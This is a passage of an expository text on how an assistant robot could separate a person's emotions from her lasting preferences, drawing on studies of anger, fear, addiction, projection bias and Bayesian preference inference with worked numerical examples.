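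The rise in violence depended on the expectations fans had before the game. The half-time score added almost nothing to the prediction of violence, even though fans have a much better idea by then of who will win. A robot that predicted disappointment from a fan's most up-to-date forecast would therefore have underestimated how badly some fans took the final result.

The timing of the violence also suggests that the emotional state is short-lived. Most games began at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and lasted about three hours. For these games, violence rose between 3 p.m. and 6 p.m., with no clear increase before or after. For games that began at 4 p.m., violence rose by 31 per cent between 6 p.m. and 9 p.m., with no clear increase after that. The estimates for these later games are imprecise because only 16 of them were unexpected losses.

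Drinking does not seem to be the whole explanation, since incidents in which police recorded alcohol or drugs did not rise significantly more than the others. But police note alcohol in only about a fifth of cases and may often miss it. The researchers did not measure anyone's emotions. They infer that disappointment was the cause from the kind of games that had an effect and from the timing. They also acknowledge that their data would look the same if some men valued violence and wanted it more after a defeat.

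The men's partners had nothing to do with the football result. People can take out their anger on someone who did not cause it. If Harriet has had a bad day at work, Robbie could misread her behaviour towards Alice by looking for its cause only in what Alice has just done.

Even after a trigger, an outburst is unlikely. On an ordinary Sunday in the football season, police received 0.85 reports of this kind of violence per 100,000 people. A rise of 10 per cent is about one extra report for every 1.2 million people. Robbie can use a model of emotion to infer that an outburst has become more likely, but seldom to predict that one is about to happen.

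Some causes of irritability may not be appraisals. Card and Dahl also found that the same kind of violence was 8 per cent higher on days when the temperature went above 80°F (27°C) than on cooler days. Heat might keep couples indoors together or lead people to drink more, but it might also make them easier to anger. A model based only on disappointed expectations would leave out causes like this one.

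### An equation for how emotions fade

Once an event has provoked an emotion, the simplest assumption is that a fixed share of it disappears in each period of time. An equation for this is:

intensity next = decay × intensity now + new appraisal

The decay factor, which is between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the emotion that remains from one moment to the next. The last term is what any new event adds, and it is 0 when nothing new happens.

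A half-life is an easier way to describe the same thing. It is the time the emotion takes to fall to half its intensity. If h is the half-life and s is the length of each step, the decay factor is:

decay = 0.5^(s/h)

Suppose Harriet's anger has a half-life of 30 minutes and Robbie updates his estimate every 10 minutes. The decay factor is 0.5^(10/30), or about 0.79. When Alice throws her book at 6 p.m., Harriet's anger jumps to 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. If nothing else happens, it then falls as follows:

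| Time | Calculation | Anger |
|---|---|---|
| 6.00 | | 8.0 |
| 6.10 | 0.79 × 8.0 | 6.3 |
| 6.20 | 0.79 × 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 6.30 | 0.79 × 5.0 | 4.0 |

By 7 p.m. Harriet's anger would be down to 2, and by 7.30 to 1. But if Alice refuses again at 6.30 and this adds another 4 units, Harriet's anger goes back up to 8. Robbie would be wrong to assume that Harriet has calmed down just because half an hour has passed since the quarrel began.

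Small annoyances can also build up. If something adds 1 unit of anger every 10 minutes, Harriet's anger climbs until it loses as much in each step as it gains, at 1/(1 − 0.79), or just under 5 units. No single incident would explain a serious outburst, so a robot that considered only the latest one could not account for how angry she was.

The same arithmetic gives each past event a fading influence on how Harriet feels now:

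intensity now = latest appraisal + decay × the one before + decay² × the one before that + …

Rutledge and colleagues (2014) proposed an equation for momentary happiness. They asked people who were gambling for small sums how happy they felt, and modelled the answers using recent rewards, expectations and the differences between the two, with older events counting for less. The equation covers happiness in general and has no term for blame, which distinguishes anger from disappointment in appraisal theory.

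The DynAffect model of Kuppens and colleagues (2010) describes how pleasant and how energetic a person feels. Each person drifts back to her own "home base" at her own speed, whereas in the simple equation everyone returns to zero. Random disturbances push her away from her home base, so the model describes changes in her mood but not their causes. Including a home base would help Robbie because some people are irritable even on a quiet day, but he would still need appraisals to predict when Harriet will be angrier than usual.

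### How long emotions last

The equation needs a half-life for each emotion, and the closest we have to a measurement is people's own reports of how long their emotions last. Verduyn and Lavrijsen (*Which emotions last longest and why*, 2014) asked 233 high school students to recall recent times they had felt particular emotions and to say how long each had lasted. The study covered 27 emotions, and each student reported on up to nine.

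It isn't obvious when an emotion ends, because someone may forget a quarrel during lunch and feel angry again in the afternoon. The researchers told half the students to count the time until they first stopped feeling the emotion, and the other half to count the time until they had fully recovered from the event. The table gives the median durations for some of the emotions.

| Emotion | Until it first stopped | Until full recovery |
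|---|---|---|
| Shame | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Fear | 1 hour | 40 minutes |
| Guilt | 4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Anxiety | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Anger | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Sadness | 48 hours | 120 hours |

Sadness lasted longest under either definition, and shame and fear were among the shortest. The figures for anger make little sense, because they imply that people recovered fully before their anger first stopped. Different students answered the two versions, and each figure came from only about 36 answers, so the contradiction is probably due to chance. A designer could therefore rely little on any single number. Only a third of the possible pairs of emotions differed reliably in how long they lasted.

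An emotion's duration can be roughly converted into a half-life. If an emotion starts at an intensity of 8 and the person stops noticing it once it falls to 1, it lasts three half-lives. Anger that lasts 2 hours would then have a half-life of 40 minutes, and anger that lasts 24 hours would have a half-life of 8 hours.

The football study fits a half-life of 40 minutes better than one of 8 hours. A game that starts at 1 p.m. ends at about 4 p.m., and Card and Dahl found no clear increase in violence between 6 p.m. and 9 p.m. With a half-life of 8 hours, most of a fan's anger would remain during that period, but with a half-life of 40 minutes, an eighth or less would. The comparison is loose, since the study's estimates are imprecise and anger about football may fade faster than anger about a quarrel at home.

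Verduyn and Lavrijsen also tried to explain why some emotions last longer than others. Emotions lasted longer if people usually felt them about important events or tended to ruminate on them, repeatedly going over their feelings and the event's consequences. Together, importance and rumination accounted for 43 per cent of the differences in duration between emotions. Part of the reason is that important events provoke stronger emotions, which take longer to fade. In the equation, doubling an emotion's initial intensity makes it last one half-life longer. But importance and rumination still accounted for 13 per cent of the differences after the researchers allowed for intensity.

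Rumination is hard to fit into the simple equation because it can keep an emotion going when nothing new has happened. One remedy is to treat each time Harriet goes over the quarrel in her mind as a new appraisal that adds to her anger. Robbie cannot see her doing this, so he should become less certain about her anger as time passes and not take a quiet evening as proof that she is calm.

All these figures rely on memory, and people may remember their longest and strongest emotions best. The students were about 17 years old on average, and adults may differ. The girls reported a median duration of about five hours, and the boys about two. With a difference this large, Robbie should probably treat any published half-life as a first guess and adjust it as he gets to know Harriet.

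### Do people decide differently after cooling off?

If anger fades, people should act differently when they have to wait before acting on it. Economists have tested this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a responder. Each gets the proposed share if the responder accepts, but neither gets anything if she rejects. People often reject very low offers even though this costs them money, and one explanation is that the offers make them angry.

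In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) had 168 students play for 10 euros. Everyone also filled in a questionnaire that took about 10 minutes. One group of responders answered the offer at once and then filled in the questionnaire. The other group saw the offer, filled in the questionnaire and then answered.

| Offer | Accepted at once | Accepted after about 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 euro | 0% | 66% |
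| 2 euros | 16% | 75% |

The delay made no significant difference to responses to higher offers. The content of the questionnaire did not seem to matter either. Some students answered neutral questions, such as their favourite colour, some did puzzles and some gave opinions on social justice. However, each group had only 42 responders, and only some of them received a low offer, so the true effect could be much smaller.

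The effect is also surprisingly large for such a short wait. With a half-life of 40 minutes, 84 per cent of a responder's anger would remain after 10 minutes. Perhaps annoyance with a stranger over a few euros fades much faster than anger with one's own family. Or perhaps many of the responders were already close to accepting, so a small drop in anger could have changed their decision. We cannot distinguish between these explanations because the experiment recorded what the students did, not how angry they were.

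An earlier and larger experiment found much less cooling off. In *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008), 1,250 people played a simplified version of the game over the internet. The proposer could split 10 euros equally or keep 8 and offer 2. After the responders accepted or rejected the offer, the researchers told them they could reconsider, and emailed them a link 24 hours later.

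Of 94 responders who received the unequal offer, 40 rejected it at first and 37 still rejected it the next day. In another version, the players divided lottery tickets with the same average value, each giving a small chance of winning 500 euros. In this version, 112 responders received the unequal offer, and the number rejecting it fell from 31 to 23. The drop was statistically significant, though most of those who had refused still did so.

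The two experiments are hard to compare directly because Grimm and Mengel's responders made a single decision, whereas the online responders had to reverse an earlier decision if they changed their minds. People may not like to admit that they have done so. About 7 per cent of the online responders who received the unequal offer never came back to reconsider, and the researchers assumed that they had not changed their minds.

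Even so, fading anger can hardly explain why 37 people refused the money a day later. With a half-life of 40 minutes, almost none of their original anger would remain after 24 hours, and with a half-life of 8 hours only an eighth would. The email may have made some of them angry again by reminding them of the offer, which would count as a new appraisal in the equation. The others may have preferred losing 2 euros to accepting an unfair division. If Robbie attributed every rejection to anger, he would miss a preference that these people still had when calm.

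### The simplest usable model

Robbie can avoid the worst errors without modelling 20 emotions or 19 appraisals. He can begin with the emotions most likely to make someone do serious harm that she did not want, and anger and fear are the obvious candidates. Sadness is also worth including because it lasts so long. A craving needs a different kind of trigger, such as the number of hours since Harriet last ate, because it may build up without any event for her to appraise.

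For each emotion, the model has to store what triggers it, how intense it is now and how quickly it decays. A trigger for anger could be as simple as:

new anger = importance × expectation × blame

Importance runs from 0 to 10. Expectation is the probability Harriet gave to things going well, as in Card and Dahl's formula for losses. Blame is 1 if she holds someone else fully responsible and 0 if she holds nobody responsible. The formula is only an illustration, but its results roughly fit appraisal theory. If the homework matters a great deal to her (10), she was 80 per cent sure Alice would do it, and she thinks Alice is being defiant (1), her anger is 8 units, as in the earlier example. If she had given it only a 20 per cent chance, her anger would be 2. If Alice cannot write because she has broken her wrist, blame is 0 and Harriet is not angry.

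Robbie will not see every trigger. Harriet may have come home angry from work, or spent the past hour brooding about a quarrel from the day before. So he should assign some probability to her being angry even when he has seen nothing that would anger her, and raise it if she is short with him or slams a door.

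## How does an emotional state change what people do?

Knowing that Harriet's anger is 8 out of 10 doesn't help Robbie unless he also knows how anger that strong affects her choices. Suppose she walks into her manager's office and resigns. Anger may have made telling him off more satisfying than usual, convinced her that she would easily find another job, or made next month's rent seem unimportant. It may also have kept her from thinking of asking for a transfer, or made her speak before she had thought at all.

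Robbie should draw a different conclusion in each case. If anger made her overconfident about finding work, she may care about money as much as ever, and looking at the job advertisements might change her mind. If anger made the telling-off more satisfying, the advertisements may have no effect.

### Changing the value of an outcome

Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, groups emotions with hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain and drug cravings as "visceral factors". Each feels good or bad in itself, usually bad, and makes some things more desirable relative to others. For example, hunger makes food more desirable, and anger makes aggression more desirable. Loewenstein distinguishes visceral factors from tastes, which are closer to what Robbie is trying to learn. Tastes change slowly, through experience and reflection, whereas visceral factors come and go with events and don't change a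 person's lasting dispositions.

In the simplest form of his mathematics, the value of something to a person is a function v(x, a, t). Here x is what she gets, a is the strength of the visceral factor that bears on it, and t is how long she has to wait. Loewenstein leaves the exact function open, but an invented one shows how it could work for Harriet:

value of shouting compared with speaking calmly = −2 + 0.5 × anger

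With β at 1, noisy rationality turns these values into probabilities.

| Anger | Shouting compared with speaking calmly | Chance that she shouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% |
| 2 | −1 | 27% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 | +2 | 88% |

If Robbie knows that her anger is at 8 and that each unit of anger adds 0.5 to the appeal of shouting, he can subtract the 4 points due to anger from the total appeal of 2 and recover her real preference of −2.

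Loewenstein also thinks that intense visceral factors make people more selfish. He points out that interrogators use hunger, pain and lack of sleep to get prisoners to betray their friends. In Russell's formula for Harriet's utility, this would look like a fall in C, the factor that represents how much she cares about Alice. A robot that estimated C only from how Harriet behaved on her worst evenings would set it too low.

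These changes can happen without a person believing anything false. Loewenstein notes that people with phobias typically know that the thing they fear is harmless, but their fear still stops them from acting on that knowledge. Robbie therefore could not help them by telling them it is harmless.

### Fear, anger and judgments of risk

Sometimes, though, emotion does seem to change what people believe. Suppose Harriet would gain 10 units from leaving her job and would lose 40 if she then spent months out of work. Her decision depends on how likely she thinks that is:

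value of resigning = 10 − probability of months out of work × 40

| Harriet's state | Probability she assigns | Value of resigning |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 50% | −10 |
| Angry | 10% | +6 |
| Afraid | 80% | −22 |

The numbers are made up, but their order follows a well-known finding. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, reported that fearful people estimated risk pessimistically and chose cautiously, while angry people estimated it optimistically and took more risks. They found this both for emotions people already had and for those the experimenters induced.

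If Robbie assumed that an angry Harriet still put the probability at 50 per cent, he could explain her resignation only by supposing that she would lose less than 20 units from months without work, when she would actually lose 40. To avoid this mistake, he has to change the probability in his model of her and keep her values the same.

Lerner and Keltner propose that people carry over the appraisals behind an emotion into judgments about other things, so someone angry about one event feels more certain about the next and more in control of it. In their data, angry people's risk estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's.

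After the attacks of 11 September 2001, *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003) supported the finding with a larger, nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. Fear raised their estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, and anger did the reverse. Men were less pessimistic than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of that gap.

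The most careful recent test, *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (2025), found less support for the theory. It was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before the results were known. The study did not support the predicted links between emotion and appetite for risk, or between emotion and optimism about negative events. It also tested hope, which is pleasant but, like fear, involves uncertainty and little control. If those appraisals drive judgments of risk, hope should sometimes make people pessimistic, but the study found no support for this either. Chambers (2024) titled the recommendation that concluded the review "Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework".

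The replication measured how angry or fearful its 780 participants generally were. It did not retest the effects of temporary anger, which Robbie needs to understand in Harriet's case. The earlier results for induced emotions still stand, but they now have less support from the theory meant to explain them. A designer could reasonably have the model assume that anger slightly lowers Harriet's estimates of risk, but should be ready to drop that assumption if her behaviour does not support it.

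If Lerner and Keltner are right that fear and anger change risk-taking in opposite directions, Robbie needs separate entries for the two. Recording her mood on one scale from good to bad would be simpler, but fear and anger would then both score, say, −6. Robbie would have to predict the same behaviour from both, and would get the direction of the effect on risk-taking wrong for one of them.

Other evidence also counts against a single scale. Loewenstein observes that fear makes people want to withdraw, while anger makes them want to attack. A robot that confused the two would be wrong about which of these a person wanted to do, a more basic error than one about risk. DeSteno, Petty and colleagues (2000), in *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood*, found that sadness and anger, both unpleasant, bias people's estimates of likelihood differently, with each emotion making events that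 match it seem more likely. Adding a scale for how energetic Harriet feels, as the DynAffect model does, would help to separate anger from sadness but not from fear, because frightened people are usually agitated too.

### Why waiting becomes harder

People in the grip of a strong feeling often seem to forget about tomorrow. Economists usually describe impatience by counting later rewards for less, with an extra reduction for everything that is not immediate:

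total value = value now + γ × (δ × value next period + δ² × value the period after + …)

δ (delta) is the ordinary discount for each period of waiting, and γ (gamma) is the extra reduction. When γ is below 1, a person plans to be patient and then changes her mind when the moment comes.

Loewenstein objects that this formula makes people equally impatient about everything. He thinks a hungry person is short-sighted about food but would probably make the same choices about money as anyone else if she couldn't spend it on food. The formula also doesn't explain why the smell from a cookie shop would make people impulsive, since the smell doesn't bring the cookie any closer in time.

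He proposes a different rule. Suppose Harriet is slightly hungry, expects to be slightly hungry tomorrow, and is indifferent between one biscuit now and two tomorrow. Now make her ravenous on both days. According to Loewenstein, she will take the one biscuit now. In symbols, where a′ is a stronger hunger than a:

if v(one, a, now) = v(two, a, tomorrow), then v(one, a′, now) > v(two, a′, tomorrow)

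She gives more weight to the hunger she feels now than to the equal hunger she expects. Food is worth more to her on both days, so its higher value alone does not explain her choice.

Some of Loewenstein's evidence comes from Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have a small treat at once or a better one if they waited for the experimenter to come back. They found it harder to wait when either treat was in front of them, even the better one they were waiting for. A photograph of the treats helped them wait. The delay was the same in every version, so it can't explain the difference. Loewenstein suggests that the real treats made the children hungry and the pictures did not.

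If anger works the same way, Harriet will overvalue telling her manager off today compared with doing so next week, even if she would be just as angry next week. In that case, Robbie should treat her as short-sighted only about the quarrel, and should not conclude that she no longer cares about her pension.

Loewenstein calls his rules propositions to stress that they are tentative. Much of his evidence is clinical descriptions and everyday examples, and the evidence on waiting is much more about hunger than anger.

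### Options that never come to mind

So far Harriet has chosen from all the options open to her. Bernheim and Rangel (2002) argue in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* that people sometimes fail to choose what they would most prefer because they do not think of it, or of some of its consequences.

Suppose Harriet is quarrelling with Alice and could shout, speak calmly or leave the room for five minutes, which are worth 0, 2 and 3 units to her. When the noisy rationality formula includes only the options she thinks of, it gives the following results.

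| Options that come to mind | Shout | Speak calmly | Leave the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 4% | 26% | 71% |
| Shouting and speaking calmly | 12% | 88% | – |
| Shouting only | 100% | – | – |

Her preferences are the same in every row. If Robbie assumes that she always considers all three options, and he never sees her leave the room, he will conclude that she dislikes leaving, when it is the option she likes best. He should count an option as rejected only if she probably thought of it. He could also suggest leaving. If she then leaves, he learns something about her preferences that he would not have learned by only watching her.

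The best evidence for this effect involves reminders. A recovering addict with a strong craving is less likely to take the drug, at least for a while, if someone reminds her of the bad consequences. She already knows about them, so the reminder can hardly work by correcting a false belief. Bernheim and Rangel make the same point about Alcoholics Anonymous, whose members keep attending meetings for years. However, nobody has objective figures for how well those meetings work, and a reminder might also help by making a person afraid.

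### The hot mode

In *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005), Bernheim and Rangel went on to consider people who do not weigh options at all. They describe two ways the brain predicts the results of an act. A fast, simple mechanism learns which acts have brought quick rewards in which circumstances, and people may experience its output as a gut feeling. Slower reasoning can foresee distant consequences and overrule the gut feeling. People rely on the fast mechanism when they have no time to think, and it often serves them well. According to the paper, addictive drugs act directly on the fast mechanism and distort its predictions.

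*Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) models a drug user who is always in one of two modes. In the cold mode, she considers every option and its consequences. In the hot mode, she takes the drug whatever her preferences are. Past use makes the hot mode more likely, because more of her surroundings remind her of the drug. When she is in the cold mode, she takes into account that using the drug today will make her more likely to enter the hot mode later.

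If h is the probability of entering the hot mode, then:

P(she smokes) = h + (1 − h) × P(she smokes in the cold mode)

Suppose Harriet is a smoker who would rather not smoke, by 2 units, so she lights up 12 per cent of the time in the cold mode. If the sight of an ashtray puts her in the hot mode 70 per cent of the time, she smokes on 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.12, or 74 per cent, of the occasions when she sees one. A craving that made smoking about 1 unit more attractive than not smoking would produce the same figure. To tell the two apart, Robbie could see what happens when cigarettes become more expensive. If the extra cost is worth 1 unit to her, the predictions are:

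| Explanation | Before the price rise | After |
|---|---|---|
| The craving makes smoking more valuable | 74% | 51% |
| The ashtray triggers the hot mode | 74% | 71% |

In the hot mode, a smoker ignores the price along with everything else. Smokers in general do buy less when prices rise, but this is consistent with the model because they make some of their choices in the cold mode. The overall figures therefore can't show whether the model is right.

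If a craving has raised the value of smoking, Harriet's choice to smoke still depends partly on what she wants, so Robbie can learn from it once he has allowed for the craving. In the hot mode, however, she would smoke whether she loved or hated it. Her behaviour is equally likely under every candidate reward function, so by Bayes' rule, observing it doesn't change Robbie's beliefs about her preferences.

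Bernheim and Rangel argue that their model explains why addicts sometimes call their choice a mistake while they are making it. They also cite American figures for 2000, when 70 per cent of current smokers wanted to quit completely and 41 per cent stopped for at least a day to try to quit, but only 4.7 per cent lasted more than three months. Soldiers who had been addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam relapsed much less than other young male addicts, perhaps because little at home reminded them of the drug.

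All this evidence is about addiction, and the model does not cover anger. If some outbursts come from a hot mode, Harriet's slap might be no evidence of whether she wants Alice hurt. Yet most anger probably leaves people some control. Loewenstein suggests that the influence of a visceral factor depends on its strength. Someone who is slightly sleepy may sensibly decide to go home early, but someone who is extremely sleepy cannot decide at all: "No one decides to fall asleep at the wheel, but many people do." Robbie might therefore adjust the values he attributes to Harriet when she is irritated, and learn almost nothing from what she does when she is extremely angry.

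*A foundation for cue triggered behavior* treats a person as a hot self and a cold self that decide together, and a cue gives the hot self more influence over the decision. The hot self's wishes need not be bad. In one of the paper's examples, a picture of a starving child makes someone want to give money.

### Emotion as a change of priorities

The theories above mostly treat emotion as something that comes between people and what they want, but some psychologists see it as part of how people pursue what they want. In Agnes Moors's goal-directed theory, people compare their situation with the one they desire and look for ways to close the gap, while several goals compete to control their behaviour. In this theory, emotional episodes occur when an especially important goal is at stake.

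Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, built a computer simulation based on this idea. Its agents explore an artificial grid and have three goals: achievement, energy and safety. The researchers first trained a controller that could act on any set of priorities among the three. They then kept the controller fixed and trained a second network to choose the priorities from the agent's current situation, with long-term survival as its overall goal. At each step the agent picks the act with the highest total:

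total = priority of achievement × value for achievement + priority of energy × value for energy + priority of safety × value for safety

Suppose gathering energy scores only for energy, with a 5, and exploring scores only for achievement, with a 6. With priorities of 0.8 for energy and 0.2 for achievement, gathering has the higher weighted score, 4 to 1.2. If the priorities are swapped, exploring scores higher, 4.8 to 1. In the simulation, the agents learned to put energy first, and to favour achievement once they could no longer replace the energy they used. They did better than agents whose priorities were fixed or set by rules the researchers wrote.

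Liu and colleagues call the changing priorities "emotional preferences", but they are not the kind of preferences Robbie is trying to learn. The nearest equivalent to what Harriet wants is the overall goal of survival, which stays the same as the priorities change. If the school rings to say that Alice is missing, Harriet will drop everything else, because her fear makes her put first what she cares about most. Robbie should not try to subtract that fear to find out how much she "really" cares.

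The simulation studies artificial agents, so it is not evidence about people, and the researchers say they are not offering a complete model of human emotion. It also could not have shown that emotions cause mistakes, because the researchers trained the agents' priorities to serve the overall goal. It does provide a precise way to write down the idea that a change of priorities can be useful. Deciding which of Harriet's emotional acts are mistakes requires a further argument.

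### Why people misjudge their own hot states

Asking Harriet is a less reliable alternative to all this modelling than it looks. People in a hot state, meaning under the influence of a strong emotion or bodily drive, find it hard to imagine being free of it, and people in a cool state find it hard to imagine being in a hot one. Psychologists call this the hot–cold empathy gap. It can distort Harriet's answer if Robbie asks her while she is angry whether she will still want to resign tomorrow, or if he asks her in advance what he should do if she ever loses her temper.

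Loewenstein describes a study that asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. A majority said they did not, but most of them changed their minds once labour began. Women who had given birth before changed their minds too, so experience had not taught them how the pain would affect their choice. Nobody switched before labour started. If the women had just cared less about the distant future, some should have switched as the date came closer.

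Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, put the gap into a formula. They argue that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the current state

A person has projection bias when α (alpha) is above 0. At 0 she predicts her future tastes correctly, and at 1 she thinks they will be the same as they are now.

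An experiment by Read and van Leeuwen allows a rough estimate of α. They asked office workers to choose a snack to receive in a week's time, either a healthy one (an apple or banana) or an unhealthy one (such as crisps or a chocolate bar). Some workers chose late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and others just after lunch. The snack would also arrive at one of these times. The table gives the share who chose the unhealthy snack.

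| | Will be hungry | Will be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry now | 78% | 42% |
| Full now | 56% | 26% |

The workers' current hunger should have made no difference to a snack they would eat a week later, but it did. Loewenstein and colleagues treat the cases in which the two states match, 78 and 26 per cent, as people's true tastes. By the noisy rationality formula with β at 1, the unhealthy snack is then worth 1.27 units more than the healthy one to a hungry person and 1.05 less to a full one. The hungry workers who would be full chose as if it would be worth 0.32 less. The formula gives:

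−0.32 = (1 − α) × (−1.05) + α × 1.27

The calculation gives an α of about 0.31. For workers who were full but would be hungry later, the same calculation gives 0.44. Both figures depend on treating all the workers as alike, and they come from choices about snacks, so they may not apply to anger.

The bias could make Harriet's answer to Robbie's question wrong. Suppose that resigning feels worth +10 to her while she is angry and will seem worth −5 once she is calm. With an α of 0.4, she predicts that tomorrow it will be worth 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 10 = +1. She sincerely tells Robbie that she will still be glad she resigned, but the next day she isn't. Robbie would do better to delay sending the letter than to rely on her forecast.

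Other people's states are hard to imagine too. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people who had been given a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one would pay only $1.85. The owners guessed that the others would pay $3.93, and the others guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both groups guessed too close to their own figure, even though they could earn money by guessing accurately. A calm person who watches a recording of Harriet slapping Alice may underestimate the force of Harriet's anger in the same way, so Robbie's designers cannot treat that person's judgment of the slap as the correct answer.

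## How can a learner separate the emotion from the preference?

When Harriet slaps Alice, Robbie can see the slap and the events that led up to it, but not how angry Harriet is or how much she cares about Alice. He can work out how likely the slap would be under each combination of emotion and preference, then use Bayes' rule to decide how much to believe each combination.

### Anger as a hidden state

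In statistics, a hidden state is something that affects what an observer sees but that the observer can't see directly. Robbie can treat Harriet's anger as one, in four steps:

1. He lists the preferences Harriet might have and gives each a prior probability.
2. He uses recent events to estimate how likely she is to be in each emotional state. Triggers and decay factors belong here.
3. He calculates how likely the act is under each pairing of a preference with an emotional state.
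4. For each preference, he averages these likelihoods over the emotional states, giving the more probable states more weight. He then puts the averages into Bayes' rule.

If the only states are angry and calm, the average is:

P(act | preference) = P(angry) × P(act | preference, angry) + P(calm) × P(act | preference, calm)

This formula assumes that a caring Harriet and a sadistic one are equally likely to be angry after the same event. Appraisal theory implies that this isn't quite true, because what angers people depends on what they want.

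### One slap, worked through

Suppose Harriet is either caring or sadistic, and Robbie starts out 99 per cent sure that she is caring. When Harriet is calm, slapping Alice rather than not slapping her is worth −4 to Harriet if she is caring and +1 if she is sadistic. Anger adds 4 to either value. These numbers are invented. With β at 1, noisy rationality gives the following chances that Harriet slaps Alice.

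| Harriet | Value of slapping | Chance that she slaps |
|---|---|---|
| Caring and calm | −4 | 1.8% |
| Caring and angry | 0 | 50% |
| Sadistic and calm | +1 | 73.1% |
| Sadistic and angry | +5 | 99.3% |

Suppose also that Harriet has a 50 per cent chance of being angry if Alice has just provoked her, and a 2 per cent chance otherwise. After a provocation, the average for a caring Harriet is:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.018 = 0.259

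For a sadistic Harriet it is:

0.5 × 0.993 + 0.5 × 0.731 = 0.862

Robbie multiplies each average by the prior and calculates the sadistic Harriet's share of the total. The table compares a learner that allows for anger with one that has no emotion term and so treats Harriet as always calm.

| Step | No emotion term | Anger term, slap provoked | Anger term, slap unprovoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that she is angry | – | 0.5 | 0.02 |
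| Chance of a slap if caring | 0.018 | 0.259 | 0.0276 |
| Chance of a slap if sadistic | 0.731 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| Caring: chance × 0.99 | 0.0178 | 0.2564 | 0.0273 |
| Sadistic: chance × 0.01 | 0.0073 | 0.0086 | 0.0074 |
| Probability that she is sadistic | 29% | 3% | 21% |

The provocation makes a caring Harriet about nine times as likely to slap Alice, but it makes little difference to a sadistic Harriet, who would probably have slapped her anyway. Even with the provocation, the slap raises the probability that Harriet is sadistic from 1 to 3 per cent.

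When Robbie has seen no provocation, the anger term helps much less. It still lowers the probability from 29 to 21 per cent, because Harriet may be angry about something he didn't see.

The same calculation updates Robbie's beliefs about Harriet's anger. After a provoked slap, the probability that she was angry rises from 50 to 95 per cent. After an unprovoked one, it rises from 2 to 29 per cent, so Robbie should watch for other signs of anger that evening.

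Robbie doesn't have to decide whether Harriet was angry. If he guessed and treated his guess as a fact, he would put the probability of sadism after a provoked slap at 2 per cent for a guess of "angry" and 29 per cent for "calm". Either answer would be far too confident, because the two guesses are equally likely to be right beforehand.

The prior also matters a great deal. If Robbie had started out believing that one person in ten was sadistic, then after a provoked slap he would be 27 per cent sure that Harriet was, even with the anger term, and 82 per cent sure without it. The results also depend on the 4 units that anger adds, a figure Robbie might get wrong.

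### False beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) applies this kind of inference to other departures from rational choice, in people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation. One of its examples is someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A learner could predict her smoking accurately and still be wrong about what she values.

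Their own test case is an imaginary diner who walks through a grid of streets with a vegetarian café, two branches of a donut shop and a noodle shop. Each restaurant gives the diner one reward on arrival and another a moment later, so donuts can be pleasant at first and regrettable afterwards. The diner divides each reward by 1 + k × d, where d is the delay before the reward arrives and k is how strongly he discounts delayed rewards.

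Under this rule, as under the economists' formula for impatience, people can abandon a patient plan when the time comes to act on it. As an invented example, suppose k is 1 for the diner, a donut is worth 6 on arrival and −4 one step later, and a meal at the café is worth 1 on arrival and 4 one step later.

| Where the diner is | Donut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps from the donut shop, 7 from the café | 0.43 | 0.57 |
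| At the donut shop, 2 steps from the café | 4.00 | 1.33 |

The diner sets out for the café but goes into the donut shop on the way. A diner who foresaw this might take a longer route to avoid the shop.

The learner has to infer how much the diner values each restaurant, which ones he thinks are open, how strongly he discounts delay, how randomly he acts and whether he foresees his own temptation. It uses Bayes' rule to compare possible combinations of these. If the diner walks towards the café but ends up with a donut, the learner infers that he either acts very randomly or gave in to temptation. If he gave in to temptation, he must value the café more than the donut shop, because he set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donut.

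A lapse can be evidence of how strong a preference is, as well as of its direction. For example, if Harriet slapped Alice when only slightly annoyed, Robbie could infer that Harriet's wish not to hurt Alice was weaker than if it had taken a furious quarrel to make her do it.

Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 people learned that the diner knew the area and saw two earlier trips that suggested he liked the café. They then rated possible explanations of a new trip. They rated temptation highest when the diner ended up with a donut and avoiding temptation highest when he took the longer route, above explanations such as a wish for variety.

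The second experiment left out the background information and asked 71 people to write their own explanations. This time, people tended to favour ordinary preferences and false beliefs over temptation. For example, some thought the diner hadn't known about a nearer donut shop. The model and the people agreed on the three leading explanations in each case. So observers can draw different conclusions from the same walk, depending on what they already know about the person.

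In the third experiment, 50 people saw the diner choose donuts twice and the café once, taking the longer route on the trip to the café. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that he preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the people thought he did. A model that left out temptation inferred that he preferred donuts, because he chose them more often.

The human result is weaker than it sounds. Its margin of error was 7 percentage points, so people may have been evenly divided. The diner was also imaginary, so there was no fact about what he really wanted. The experiment shows that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but people can misjudge each other's preferences. Evans and colleagues say a better standard than human judgment is a priority for further work.

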